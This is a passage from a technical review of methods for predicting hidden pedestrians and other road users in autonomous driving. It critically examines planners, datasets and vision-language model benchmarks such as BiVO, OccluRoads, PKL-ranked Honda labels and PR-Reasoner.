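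The researchers tested BiVO on nuScenes, a set of recordings from self-driving test vehicles. After each planner chose a path, they recalculated that path's penalty score using the true movements of all recorded road users. The penalty rises with hard acceleration, deviation from the lane, closeness to other road users and distance from the recorded car's actual path. The table shows how much worse each planner did than one that knew about every recorded road user from the start.

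| Planner | Extra cost, all scenes | Extra cost, critical scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores hidden road users | 0.31% | 8.03% |
| Uses the occupancy grid, without learned paths | 15.64% | 10.20% |
| Uses BiVO | 8.92% | 5.97% |

In 98% of scenes, the planner that ignored hidden road users chose the same path as the one that was given data on all of them. BiVO improved plans in the few critical scenes where hidden road users affected the path, but it made the average plan considerably worse. The grid alone made plans worse even in critical scenes, because a grid does not show where a hidden road user is heading.

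This does not mean that a car should ignore hidden road users. The scoring formula penalizes any departure from the recorded driver's progress, so caution scores badly whenever nobody appears. Whether BiVO's caution is worthwhile depends on how heavily the formula weighs a likely collision against a small delay, a balance the researchers set by hand.

Christianos and colleagues also reconstructed a scene in which a cyclist crosses from behind a stopped truck. With BiVO, the car passed at 3.65 m/s instead of 4 m/s and kept 1.6 m farther from the hidden area before the cyclist came into view. The car therefore anticipated the cyclist, though mostly by steering. With a half-second reaction time and braking at 7 m/s², the lower speed shortens the stopping distance by less than 40 cm. A cyclist at 4 m/s would need another 0.4 s to cross the extra 1.6 m, and the car would also see the cyclist sooner.

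In a closed-loop test, BiVO's cost was 0.9% lower than that of the planner that ignored hidden road users and, oddly, also 0.9% lower than that of the planner with full information. Christianos and colleagues suspect that the recordings lack some hidden road users, who then appear suddenly in the simulation. The other road users also repeated their recorded movements whatever the ego vehicle did, which can cause collisions that would not happen in real traffic. A difference of less than 1% under these conditions is weak evidence of better driving.

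### Training on people the sensors did record

Recordings made from a car contain only the road users its sensors detected, which is a problem for both training and testing. Researchers usually create hidden road users artificially, by calculating which of the recorded ones another vehicle would have hidden from view. Someone who stayed behind a wall throughout is still missing from the data. Testing then counts a correct prediction of that person as a false alarm, and in training the model learns that the place was empty. Filming from above, as at the Stanford researchers' intersection, largely avoids the problem but requires a camera over every street.

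The European patent application *Probabilistic Prediction of Occluded Pedestrians and Other Animate Objects in Automotive Environments* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), published on 13 May 2026, describes how to use ordinary recordings to train a diffusion model, the type of neural network behind many image generators. The sensors recorded a real pedestrian or other target in the scene, so its correct position is known. The inventors disguise that position with a series of random shifts, and the model learns to reverse them using the lanes and the other objects in the scene.

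The trained model then produces maps of where people are likely to be in the hidden parts of other scenes, and a second model learns to reproduce those maps. Only the second model needs to run in the car. If it predicts that the probability of a person being in a hidden place is above a threshold, the car takes avoiding action. The threshold can depend on the distance to that place, the type of vehicle and the state of the road surface. This resembles the expected-harm rule, under which a car should act on a lower probability when the road is wet, because it would take longer to stop.

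IPQwery's *Waymo LLC*, a database listing of the company's patents and trademarks, shows that Waymo filed the American version of the application on 11 November 2024 and that it is still pending. Waymo was therefore working on hidden pedestrians at least 14 months before the Santa Monica collision. Companies can apply for patents on methods their cars do not use, so the application does not show whether the car that hit the girl had anything like this one.

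Masking also has weaknesses, because sensors record people in visible places, who may not behave like people standing between parked vans. In addition, the first model is trained to predict where a person is, given that there is one, but planning requires an estimate of whether anyone is there at all. The application's claims include no step that checks the probabilities against how often hidden places contain someone.

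Another pending Waymo application in the IPQwery listing, filed in March 2026, proposes giving phantom road users realistic characteristics. Waymo would draw these from a distribution of what many of its cars have observed at a location, such as how fast people move there. That could replace the single maximum speed used for all phantom pedestrians in reachable-set planners, at least where the fleet has seen enough people.

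### Drivers who give no clue

All the methods that read behaviour depend on another driver having noticed the hidden person. If that driver is looking at a phone, or the person is hidden from both vehicles, the driver carries on as normal, and the lack of a reaction is misleading. In an example from Itkina and colleagues, a driver who had been blocking the view begins to turn left, and the model marks the space ahead of that driver as free. They suggest this may indicate that the ego vehicle can safely go too. But the first driver may have misjudged the gap, or the gap may have room for only one car. It would be safer to use other drivers' behaviour only as a reason for more caution, such as when they brake.

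The evidence can also come too late. The driver sensor model needs one second of uninterrupted motion, during which a car at 30 km/h travels more than 8 m. If the other driver brakes only when a child runs out, the self-driving car may see the child before the model can infer anything from the braking.

In Santa Monica, the vehicles in the opposite lane, including the one the girl got out of, were waiting at the stop sign. A model that had learned to interpret queues correctly would therefore have had little reason to raise its estimate that a road user was hidden.

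A lone parked van provides even less evidence of hidden road users, because nobody is driving it. With no other traffic nearby, the self-driving car has to rely on cues in the scene, such as a bus stop or a school gate beside the van.

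## OccluRoads: predicting a fully hidden pedestrian from the scene

A driver who sees a zebra crossing with bushes beside it and a car braking in front of it will probably expect someone to be crossing. In *Prediction of Occluded Pedestrians in Road Scenes using Human-like Reasoning*, Melo, Martín and colleagues (2024) at the University of Alcalá in Spain tried to reproduce this reasoning in software by combining other vehicles' behaviour with fixed features of the street. They also built OccluRoads, a set of video clips, because existing pedestrian datasets contained few fully hidden people.

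### The clips and their labels

OccluRoads has 99 clips, each 9 to 40 seconds long. The team filmed 40 of them in Spain with a camera inside a car, and made the other 59 in the CARLA simulator. The simulated pedestrians copied the behaviour of real people in virtual reality instead of following a script. Seventy clips include a hidden pedestrian and 29 have no pedestrian. Across all clips, 8,459 frames have a hidden pedestrian, 9,735 have a visible one and 21,520 have none.

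The researchers ran a standard object detector, YOLOv8, on the frames. If it found a pedestrian, they labelled that person as visible. If it found nobody, a human checked the frame and labelled it "occluded" if a pedestrian was nonetheless in the scene. The hidden pedestrians come into view some frames later, which is presumably how the checker knew they were there.

This procedure makes the labels looser than the paper's phrase "entirely invisible" suggests. A pedestrian counts as fully occluded if less than 25% of the body is visible, so someone whose head shows above a car bonnet still counts. Someone in plain view whom YOLOv8 missed would count as partially occluded, and someone who stayed behind a van throughout the clip would probably count as absent.

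The other labels describe the context. For each clip, they record whether there is a zebra crossing, how many lanes the road has, and whether the surroundings are clear or have vegetation. For each vehicle in each frame, they record its position, its rough distance, whether its brake lights are on, and whether it is stopped, speeding up, slowing down or moving steadily. No label covers schools, bus stops or the time of day.

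### From labels to a graph

The method first turns the labels into a knowledge graph, a network of facts, each written as a triple of subject, relation and object. One triple might be (road scene, there is, zebra crossing). Each video frame has its own entry in the graph, with links to the frames before and after it, to the vehicles present, and to a record of whether a pedestrian was hidden.

A program called ComplEx then converts every entry and relation into an embedding, a list of numbers, here 150 complex numbers. It scores a triple by multiplying the three lists together position by position:

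score(s, r, o) = Re( Σ sₖ · rₖ · ōₖ )

Re takes the real part of the sum, and the bar marks the complex conjugate, which flips the sign of the imaginary part. Because of the conjugate, swapping subject and object can change the score, as it should for a relation that works in only one direction. During training, the program adjusts the numbers so that true triples score higher than false ones. It makes 15 false triples for each true one by replacing an entry with a wrong one.

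The last step applies Bayes' rule. The team took this step from its earlier work on pedestrians who are already visible. In that work, Melo, Herrera-Quintero and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge-based explainable pedestrian behavior predictor*, used cues such as gaze and distance from the kerb to predict whether someone would cross. For a hypothesis h and observed facts e₁ to eₙ, the program calculates

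P(h | e) = P(h) · P(e₁ | h) · … · P(eₙ | h) / ( P(e₁) · … · P(eₙ) )

It gets each probability on the right by scoring a triple with the embeddings. It then repeats the calculation for the opposite hypothesis and chooses the more probable of the two.

### One scene from labels to output

In Melo and colleagues' example for hidden pedestrians, the road has a zebra crossing and vegetation, and a nearby vehicle to the front left is slowing down with its brake lights on. The paper gives no probabilities for this scene, so the values below are invented and assume that someone is hidden in 30% of scenes.

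| Fact | Probability if a pedestrian is hidden | Probability if nobody is there |
|---|---|---|
| Zebra crossing | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Vegetation | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Vehicle near, front left | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Vehicle slowing down | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Brake lights on | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Multiplying the numbers in each column, then multiplying the results by 0.3 and 0.7 respectively, gives 0.0403 for a hidden pedestrian and 0.0025 for no pedestrian. The program would therefore predict a pedestrian. If these are the only two possibilities, the chance that someone is there is 94%.

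That figure is too high because a car that is slowing down nearly always has its brake lights on, so the calculation counts much of the same evidence twice. Without the last row, the chance is 80%. The double counting is probably worst in the real clips, where the researchers used brake lights to judge whether a vehicle was slowing down, then checked against the footage.

The formula also wrongly treats the facts in the denominator as independent, although a hidden pedestrian makes several of them more likely at once, so with the invented values it gives a hidden pedestrian a "probability" of 2.24. This doesn't change which hypothesis scores higher, because the program divides both by the same number. But a planner that weighs the chance of a pedestrian against the drawbacks of slowing down could not use the result. Dividing by the sum of the two products, as was done for the 94% figure,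 would keep it between 0 and 1.

The method lets a developer see which facts led to a warning. This is much harder with a neural network that works directly from images.

### Scores on real and virtual clips

The program predicts whether a pedestrian will be hidden in the scene 30 frames later, or 1.2 s at 25 frames per second. A car at 30 km/h covers 10 m in that time. Melo and colleagues report precision, recall and the F1 score, which combines the two:

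F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

They trained on 32 real and 50 virtual clips, separately and together, and tested on the remaining 8 real and 9 virtual ones.

| Training clips | Real test clips: precision / recall / F1 | Virtual test clips: precision / recall / F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.81 / 0.92 / 0.86 | 0.82 / 0.68 / 0.74 |
| Virtual | 0.87 / 0.91 / 0.89 | 0.94 / 0.94 / 0.94 |
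| Both | 0.63 / 1.00 / 0.77 | 0.75 / 1.00 / 0.86 |

The program trained only on simulated clips did slightly better on clips of real streets than the one trained on real clips. Melo and colleagues credit the simulator's exact records of speed and braking. But there were only eight real test clips, so one unusual clip could account for the difference. The paper also gives a second, lower F1 of 0.80 for the same simulated training and real testing, without explaining the discrepancy.

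The bottom row is also odd, because adding more training data to the virtual data made the program perform worse. Its recall of 1.00 means it missed no hidden pedestrian, but a program that always raised an alarm would also achieve that, and its precision would equal the share of test cases with a hidden pedestrian. The paper does not give that share, so the combined training may have produced little more than a constant alarm.

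In the main comparison, the method had an F1 score of 0.91. Two neural networks trained on the images, a vision transformer and a convolutional network, scored 0.49 and 0.51. The paper's improvement of "up to 42%" is in percentage points.

The comparison was uneven because the networks had to learn the relevant cues from the images in fewer than a hundred clips, whereas the graph method received those cues as labels that people had helped to prepare. The result shows that the labels are informative, but not that the graph or the embeddings add anything. Melo and colleagues did not test two simpler methods. There are so few labels that a developer could count how often each one occurs with and without a hidden pedestrian and apply Bayes' rule to those frequencies. An even simpler program would raise an alarm whenever a nearby vehicle's brake lights came on.

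### Later work

The paper appeared in the proceedings of the 2025 IEEE Intelligent Vehicles Symposium. Consorcio Madroño's publication list for Miguel Ángel Sotelo Vázquez, one of the paper's authors, showed no later version as of November 2025. The OccluRoads website still describes 99 clips and an F1 score of 0.91. The data are available there on request, so other researchers could run the missing comparisons.

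In a May 2026 conference talk, *The Use of Contextual Reasoning for Road Users' Behaviour Prediction*, Sotelo (2026) expanded the list of cues to include whether the lane is free in front of the vehicle ahead and whether the car's own lane is free. These cues help rule out a queue as the reason for braking. The slides include no new scores for hidden pedestrians.

Other researchers are building larger graphs. *A Semantic Knowledge Graph Construction Pipeline for Vehicle Intention Prediction in nuScenes* (2026) turns 404 frames of recorded driving into 211,335 triples, more than 500 per frame, which others could use to train embeddings. The graph describes how road users move relative to the car and the risk of colliding with them, and is designed for predicting what vehicles will do.

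### Classifying the gaps between parked cars

For a master's project at the University of Malta, *Occluded pedestrian detection by pre-detecting potentially dangerous regions*, Scicluna (2024) built a program that finds the gaps between parked vehicles where people can emerge. The program crops each gap from a camera image. The neural network VGG19, already trained on other images, then extracts features from the crop, and a classifier labels the gap "safe" or "dangerous".

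"Dangerous" is misleading here, because it means a pedestrian is already emerging from the gap. An empty-looking gap outside a school counts as safe even if a child is crouching behind the bumper. The classifier can therefore help a car react quickly, while the OccluRoads predictor could in principle help it anticipate a pedestrian who is still hidden.

Scicluna's program correctly classified 93.84% of dangerous gaps and 89.39% of safe ones, in less than 250 ms. A car at 30 km/h travels about 2 m in 250 ms. On a street with 20 safe gaps, the program would raise about two false alarms. These would be more disruptive than false predictions of a hidden person, because a car should brake hard when it detects someone stepping out.

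The first half of the program may be more useful for anticipation than the second. Once it has located a gap, a planner could slow the car or move it over before anyone appears. The planner could also use a nearby school or bus stop to decide which gaps to respond to.

### Empty scenes that match

To test whether a model can predict hidden pedestrians, researchers need comparison scenes that have no pedestrian but are otherwise similar. Melo and colleagues do not describe matching their scenes in this way. In their scenes without pedestrians, vehicles mostly move steadily with their brake lights off, while in scenes with a hidden pedestrian they are usually slowing down. A program could therefore score well by linking brake lights to pedestrians, and the test would not show how often it raised a false alarm when a driver braked for another reason. Zebra crossings were more common in the scenes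 without pedestrians, a difference that reflects where the team filmed more than where people cross.

*A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* shows one way to match scenes. The researchers inserted a vehicle with a pedestrian hidden behind it into reconstructions of real streets, then made a control version of each scene with the same vehicle in the same place but no pedestrian. A model trained without the controls avoided a collision in 94.4% of test cases, but only because it braked indiscriminately. The best model trained with controls avoided a collision in 76.5% of test cases and braked unnecessarily in at most 1.3% of the control scenes.

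These pairs are good for testing how a car drives, but they cannot test whether it can tell that someone is hidden, because the two versions look the same until the pedestrian emerges. The right response to both is to slow down, as the car does in the example drives used for training. To test prediction, researchers would have to film the same crossing or row of parked cars many times, with and without a hidden pedestrian, and keep the other drivers' behavior in the recordings.

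Image editing can produce pairs with less work. *Hidden Footprints* (2020) describes how Chien and colleagues erased some of the labelled pedestrians from photographs and trained a model to detect where people were missing. However, a model may learn to recognise traces of the editing. The erased pedestrians were also in plain view, so their locations may not be typical of hidden pedestrians.

### Remembering the place

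A model can also appear to infer what is hidden because it has seen the place before. In *Don't Test Where You Trained*, Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026) found that 89.6% of the test scenes in NAVSIM, a widely used driving benchmark, lie within 4 m of a training scene. They created a new split in which training and test scenes come from separate places, and compared models trained on it with models trained on the original split. On the same test scenes, models that used sensors had driving scores 3.4 to 6.1 points lower out of 100 when trained on the new split. A model without sensors, which could not recognise a place, scored only 1.5 points lower.

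The predicted maps are stronger evidence of memory. With the original split, a model called DiffusionDrive mapped the road almost equally well in areas its cameras could and could not see, with overlap scores of 0.659 and 0.654 out of 1. The scores fell to 0.538 and 0.480 in places it had never visited, so its original score for hidden areas came partly from memory of earlier drives.

The graph method is less prone to this problem because it receives a short list of facts instead of an image. But the number of lanes, the vegetation and the zebra crossing stay the same throughout a clip, and with only 32 real training clips, their combination could partly identify a street. Melo and colleagues do not say whether training and test clips share locations.

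### Using the predictor in a car

A car could produce most of the labels without human help. It could take lanes and crossings from a map, measure other vehicles' speeds with radar, and detect brake lights with a neural network, as the researchers did. An image-and-text model could describe the surroundings. But these methods would make mistakes, and a car would not have people to check and correct its labels, so the F1 of 0.91 is probably higher than a car would achieve on similar scenes.

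Some cues would also be missing on certain streets. In Santa Monica, the Waymo car was facing the queue, so it could not have seen the brake lights. The OccluRoads labels also do not include schools.

The score would fall much further in ordinary driving, where hidden pedestrians are rarer. If the test clips had the same mix as the whole dataset, a pedestrian would be hidden in 28% of the frames where nobody is visible. The published precision of 0.89 and recall of 0.93 would then imply a false alarm in about 4.5% of the frames with no hidden pedestrian. If a pedestrian were hidden in only 1 frame in 1,000, the same program would have a precision of 2% and an F1 of 0.04. Under the expected-harm rule, such warnings could still justify easing off the accelerator.

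## Asking vision-language models what may be hidden

The OccluRoads predictor could use only the cues its developers had labelled, and schools were not among them. A vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text and produces text, is trained on enormous numbers of pictures and documents, so it may already associate a school gate, a crossing guard and a line of stopped cars with children, without anyone writing a rule. A developer can give it images of the street and ask who might be out of sight.

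But a VLM can nearly always name something that might be hidden, and a car cannot slow down for every possibility. Researchers at the Honda Research Institute and Drexel University therefore trained VLMs to pick out the hidden road users who matter most to the car's plan, using a measure called planning KL-divergence (PKL) to identify them.

### How much a hidden road user would change the plan

*Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (Philion, Kar and Fidler, 2020) introduced PKL, a metric for grading object detectors. Ordinary scores penalize missing a parked car in the distance as much as missing a car braking directly ahead. PKL penalizes a mistake only to the extent that it changes where the self-driving car would go.

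The calculation needs a planner, in this case a neural network that learned from about 1.2 million recorded vehicle paths. It receives a map and a list of road users, divides the surroundings into 30 cm cells, and predicts how likely the car is to be in each cell at 16 moments over the next four seconds. PKL compares two runs of this planner, one with everyone who is really there and one with only the road users the detector found:

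PKL = Σ D(P‖Q), where D(P‖Q) = Σ P·ln(P/Q)

P is the probability of a cell when the planner's input includes every road user, and Q is its probability when some are missing. The inner sum runs over the cells and the outer sum over the future moments. PKL is zero if the missing road users make no difference to the plan.

Chahe, Naes and colleagues (2026), in *What's Hidden Matters*, use the same calculation to rank hidden road users. They first run the planner with only the visible ones, then add one hidden road user h and measure how much closer the plan comes to the fully informed one:

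Gain(h) = PKL(visible) − PKL(visible and h)

Suppose a cyclist and a parked car are both hidden near a junction. To keep the calculation short, this example uses one future moment and two cells. One cell is before the junction, where the self-driving car will be if it slows down, and the other is beyond the junction.

| Road users the planner knows about | Chance that it slows down | PKL | Gain |
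|---|---|---|---|
| Visible ones only | 10% | 1.36 | – |
| Visible ones and the parked car | 12% | 1.22 | 0.14 |
| Visible ones and the cyclist | 78% | 0.001 | 1.36 |
| Everyone | 80% | 0 | – |

Knowing about the cyclist is worth almost ten times as much to the planner as knowing about the parked car.

To compare PKL with human judgment, Philion and colleagues showed workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, pairs of detection errors that PKL and a standard score ranked in opposite orders, and asked which error was more dangerous. The workers agreed with PKL in 79% of 730 responses. However, *The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics* (2020) points out that the planner does not receive the car's route, so it may be unable to determine whether to turn left or right at an intersection. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) also found serious perception errors that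 PKL missed.

Hidden road users are a further problem because the planner learned from drivers who could not see them either. If drivers in the recordings passed a van at full speed because it hid a pedestrian, the planner learns that a pedestrian in that position makes little difference. PKL could then give a low rank to the people drivers failed to anticipate.

### The Honda benchmark

Chahe and colleagues started from the nuScenes recordings, which the BiVO researchers also used. They counted a road user as hidden if less than 40% of its outline was visible to the cameras. They cut the recordings into two-second windows, ranked these by PKL, and kept the top 1,000 from the training recordings and the top 250 from the validation recordings. Each window contains images from six cameras at three moments, one second apart.

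GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, wrote the labels. It received the images together with the hidden road user's true class and a box marking its position. For each moment it recorded the following:

- the class of the hidden road user, and what they were probably about to do
- the visual cue that gave them away, and the camera that showed it
- the object blocking the view, and the type of occlusion
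- a priority (high, medium or low) and a direction, such as ahead-left

The VLMs under test had to produce the same description from the images alone. Without special training, the best of them, Qwen2.5-VL with 72 billion parameters, averaged 44% accuracy over the seven multiple-choice items. Chahe and colleagues then trained most of the models further (fine-tuned them) on the 1,000 training windows.

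| Model (parameters) | Average accuracy before fine-tuning | Average accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL (3 billion) | 23.3% | 47.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL (7 billion) | 30.1% | 54.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL (72 billion) | 44.0% | – |
| InternVL3.5 (1 billion) | 9.2% | 54.5% |
| InternVL3.5 (8 billion) | 43.8% | 56.5% |
| InternVL3.5 (14 billion) | 37.4% | 59.4% |
| Gemma-3 (12 billion) | 26.7% | 58.9% |

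After fine-tuning, a model with 3 billion parameters did better than one 24 times its size that had not been fine-tuned. Some of the improvement probably came from learning how to fill in the form. Before fine-tuning, the smallest InternVL model named the right class 64% of the time, the third-best result, but scored zero on the other six items, which suggests that it left them blank or answered in the wrong format.

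The choice of training scenes also mattered. Two models trained on randomly chosen hidden road users averaged 40.5% and 42.9%, while the same models trained on the PKL selection averaged 54.3% and 56.5%, a relative gain of about a third. But Chahe and colleagues tested both versions on scenes that PKL had selected, so only the versions trained on the PKL selection had seen the same kind of scene in training. A test on randomly chosen scenes would show whether the benefit of PKL selection is more general.

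### What a constant answer would score

The paper gives no score for a program that ignores the images and always picks the same answer, but this score can be calculated from the published figures for three of the items. If a fraction p of the labels have a certain value, a program that always gives that value has an accuracy of p and a frequency-weighted average F1 score of 2p²/(1 + p). For p = 54.8%, the F1 score is 0.388. Several models, including two of the fine-tuned ones, have exactly this accuracy and F1 score for priority, so they almost certainly gave every hidden road user the same priority. The same reasoning works for the visual cue and the type of occlusion.

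| Item | Same answer every time | Best model before fine-tuning | Best general-purpose model after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual cue | 71.2% | 80.0% | 81.2% |
| Type of occlusion | 49.6% | 69.2% | 67.6% |
| Priority | 54.8% | 54.8% | 57.6% |

On these items, fine-tuning mostly raised the weaker models to a level that some model had already reached without it. On priority, the item a planner could use most directly, the best fine-tuned model beat a constant answer by less than three percentage points. Its F1 of 0.512 was clearly higher than the constant answer's, so it had learned to distinguish some cases.

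The priority labels are also questionable. If one value covers 54.8% of them, GPT-5 rated at most 54.8% of these road users as high priority, even though PKL had selected every scene because a hidden road user would change the car's plan. Either GPT-5's ratings or PKL's selections must often be wrong, and a model trained on GPT-5's ratings learns to reproduce them whether or not they are correct.

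### Labels from a model that knew the answer

Giving GPT-5 the hidden road user's class and position kept it from labelling a truck as a pedestrian, but it then had to name a visual cue for something it already knew was there. A person who knows that a truck is behind a fence can find a shadow or a gap that seems to reveal it, and GPT-5 may have done the same. The VLMs would then lose marks for missing a cue that nobody could have used.

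Chahe and colleagues checked a sample of the labels by hand but did not report an error rate. They acknowledge that relying on one model may build its biases into the data, and suggest using several models or more human checking. A simple test would be to show people the images without the answer and measure how often they identify the hidden road user. If they rarely can, a VLM's low score is weak evidence that it reasons poorly.

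The 40% threshold also raises doubt about whether the test measures anticipation. A single cue accounts for 71.2% of the test labels. The paper does not name it, but it is most likely "partial visibility", one of the cues GPT-5 could choose. If so, most of the test is about recognising a vehicle from the part that shows. That is a useful skill, but a car that slows down for a partly visible road user is reacting to someone who has already begun to emerge.

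The researchers also chose only scenes that contain an important hidden road user. The models never had to determine whether anyone was there, so the benchmark cannot measure false alarms. A car using one of these models on an ordinary street might repeatedly receive confident descriptions of hidden trucks that do not exist. Chahe and colleagues leave closed-loop driving tests to future work.

### Latent hazards on Bangladeshi roads

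In *BD-HazardVLM*, Al Maruf, Islam and colleagues (2026) did include scenes without a hazard. Their 500 photographs from Bangladesh show rickshaws, roadside markets, informal crossings and buses that block the view. They labelled 445 as containing a major hazard and 55 as containing none. They tested three small open models, two of them compressed to fit the available memory.

All three were right about whether a hazard was present in 88.0% to 89.2% of the images. Always answering "yes" would have scored 89.0%.

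They did far worse when asked whether the risk was immediate or latent, meaning it might develop later. InternVL3-8B was right 12.4% of the time, Qwen2.5-VL-7B 9.2% and MiniCPM-V-4.6 only 1.6%. Answering "latent" every time would have scored 80.8%, because 404 of the 500 images had that label. MiniCPM never answered "latent"; it answered "immediate" for 217 images and "both" for the other 283, although no image was labelled "both".

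Such extreme scores suggest that the models used the words in a different sense from the annotators. A photograph does not show how fast anything is moving, so a pedestrian at the roadside could be about to step out or waiting for a bus. Four undergraduates labelled 125 images each, and two of them then reviewed the whole set, including their own work. Nobody measured how often two people would independently choose the same label. The scores are good evidence that these models did not make the same distinction as the annotators, but weaker evidence that they could not recognise danger.

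Qwen named a rickshaw as the main hazard in 426 of the 500 images, while the annotators did so in only 205. It identified the type of hazard correctly in 38.2% of images, the best of the three models, but always answering "rickshaw" would have scored 41.0%. InternVL was the most accurate on severity, at 61.2%, but recognised none of the 58 hazards the annotators considered severe.

For a car, the recommended action matters more than the category. The models' advice overlapped with the annotators' in 67% to 73% of images, mostly because the models often recommended slowing down and preparing to brake. They were poor at choosing more specific responses, such as watching a blocked area or not overtaking. A car that followed advice to slow down in nearly every image would often brake unnecessarily, like a planner that brakes for every van.

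### Learning from the moments before a hazard appears

In *Predicting Risks Before They Happen*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) built a dataset of 523 driving scenarios focused on the time before a hazard comes into view. In each scenario, they marked when a warning sign, or precursor, first appears, when the hazard itself becomes visible, and when the collision or near-collision happens. A precursor might be a car ahead braking for no visible reason. The median time from precursor to visible hazard is 1.63 s, during which a car at 50 km/h travels almost 23 m.

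The models receive five frames covering two seconds, all from before the hazard is visible, which makes this a stricter test of prediction than the Honda benchmark. In 245 of the scenarios, the risk comes from a blind zone. The rest include falling cargo, skidding vehicles and poor visibility.

Liu and colleagues call their trained models PR-Reasoner. Each one has to reason in five steps, here for a car that brakes unexpectedly on a motorway:

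1. Describe the scene.
2. Identify the precursor (the brake lights of the car ahead).
3. Infer the risk (an obstacle hidden beyond that car).
4. Suggest a response in words.
5. Give a command the driving software could use, such as slowing down and keeping lane.

The models trained first on general driving data, then on complete answers for these scenarios and on separate questions about each step. Another VLM, Qwen-VL-max, graded the results from 0 to 1 against reference answers.

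| Measure | InternVL3.5-4B, before and after training | Qwen3-VL-8B, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct inference of the risk | 0.291 → 0.368 | 0.359 → 0.389 |
| Avoiding false risks | 0.098 → 0.162 | 0.043 → 0.261 |
| Quality of the driving action | 0.504 → 0.832 | 0.595 → 0.807 |

The paper calls its second measure "FalseRisk", although a higher score is better. The score falls when a model invents a road user, describes behaviour that the images do not support or proposes an implausible hazard. The best score was 0.261, or 0.78 on the grader's original scale, where 0 means completely incorrect and 1 means weakly correct. So even the best model usually made claims about risk that the scene did not support.

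Every scenario in the dataset leads to a real hazard, so FalseRisk penalises a model for warning of the wrong hazard but cannot measure how often it warns when there is none, which is what a false alarm means for the other methods. The dataset contains no cars that brake unexpectedly because the driver has missed a turning, for example, so a model cannot learn from it how often unexpected braking is harmless.

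The models improved much more at choosing a driving action than at inferring the risk behind it. With about 78 test scenarios, the gains in inferring the risk are within the margin of error for both models in the table. The models may have learned mainly that slowing down is the right answer in this dataset. The grader deducted marks for unnecessary braking, but some braking was nearly always justified.

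The labels are better grounded than those in the Honda benchmark, because two experts first agreed on the precursor and the hazard. Three AI models then wrote the detailed answers from what the experts had agreed, and experts audited 10% of these answers and sent back 3.8% of those they checked. But Qwen models helped write the reference answers, graded the test and were among the models tested, so the grading could favour answers in their own style.

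### Whether the training helps a planner

Liu and colleagues also tested whether the training was useful for driving. They fed the internal activations of Qwen3-VL-8B (the numbers it computes before producing any words) into a small planner and scored the planned paths on NAVSIM, the benchmark of recorded driving in which most test scenes lie close to a training scene. The planner scored 67.13 out of 100 with the original VLM and 71.09 with the trained one. Asking the original model to look for precursors made no difference.

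The planner's score for avoiding collisions rose from 92.9 to 94.4, and its score for progress rose from 63.6 to 66.8, so it did not improve simply by driving more slowly.

It is less clear that learning about hidden hazards caused the improvement. PR-Reasoner's training includes general driving data, and the comparison has no version trained on that data alone. It leaves out planners that don't use a VLM and does not score scenes with a blocked view separately. NAVSIM is also an open-loop test.

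### What newer models do

All the models in these three studies have open weights, and most are small. The strongest models of late 2026 do considerably better on some related tasks, but the available tests mostly cover visible hazards.

In *Same Clip, Different Moment*, Vasileva (2026) showed dashcam and everyday footage to six recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon. Each model saw five seconds of video at a time and had to decide whether to warn. Three people judged a sample of the same footage. All six models were worse than the average person at distinguishing the moment just after a hazard began from the moment just before it, but Astra and Argon came close.

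Opus 5.5 warned too readily and Nemotron-3.5-Super-VL too rarely. One second before the marked start of the hazard, Opus 5.5 warned in 57% of clips, compared with 25% for the people. Half a second before the accident, Nemotron-3.5-Super-VL warned in only 19%, compared with 84% for the people. On footage without any hazard, Opus 5.5 warned in 16% of the five-second windows, Astra in 9% and Argon in 7%.

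Vasileva then used a video editor to erase the road user who caused the accident. In the 81 clips where this worked, Astra and Argon still warned in 10 and Opus 5.5 in 25, while a person who did not know about the editing warned in 6. Recent models can therefore respond to a specific road user and not just to a busy street. The result is harder to interpret when someone may be hidden, because a warning may be the right response to a blocked view even with nobody in sight. Some of Opus 5.5's extra warnings could be sensible caution, although the human observer rarely saw a reason for them.

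These false-warning rates look much lower than those *PaSBench-Video* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reported in May for earlier models. Claude Opus 4.7 gave at least one false warning in 82% of ordinary driving clips and averaged almost 39 per clip. But the two sets of figures do not show how much the models have improved, because Zhao and colleagues queried the models every 0.3 s and counted whole clips, while Vasileva counted single windows and included footage from homes.

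### Asking which blind spots matter

A developer can also ask a VLM which objects block a view that the driver needs, an easier question than who is hidden. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) used this question in *Selective Cooperative Perception via Blind Spot Reasoning and Agentic Dialogue* to decide when a car should request another vehicle's observations.

An ordinary object detector first lists the vehicles and other objects in the image and describes their rough size and position in words. The VLM then checks whether each object hides anything. Finally, it takes into account what the car is about to do, because a van in the left-hand lane may block the view of a large area that doesn't matter to a car going straight on.

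Experienced drivers marked the objects that created important blind spots. GPT-4o found 80.0% of these objects and wrongly flagged 4.7% of the others, while Claude-3 found 83.3% and wrongly flagged 2.3%. Both models are well over a year old. A small open model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, found only 3.3%. All three detection rates are multiples of 1/30, so the test may have contained as few as 30 important blind spots, in which case Claude-3 found only one more than GPT-4o.

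This is better evidence than the Honda scores that VLMs can support anticipation, because people wrote the labels and the test counted false alarms. A reachable-set planner can work out where a phantom could go, but not which gaps to place one in. A VLM could help choose those gaps, but it would still have to estimate how likely a person is to be there, and Ma and colleagues did not ask for probabilities.

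### From an answer to a slower car

A VLM's warning is useful only if it comes before the hidden person appears. PR-Reasoner's 8-billion-parameter version took 2.35 s to write its full answer, longer than the median 1.63 s between a precursor and the visible hazard. The 4-billion-parameter version took 1.49 s, which would leave about 0.14 s in the median case. In Ma and colleagues' test, GPT-4o and Claude-3 took 12 to 15 s per image, during which a car at 30 km/h would travel at least 100 m. Chahe and colleagues report times of 47 to 323 ms and suggest running the VLM a few times a second alongside the main software.

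Slow models are least useful for sudden cues such as brake lights. A school, a bus stop or a row of parked vans stays in view for much longer, so even a model that takes two seconds to run could prompt the planner to lower the car's speed for the whole street.

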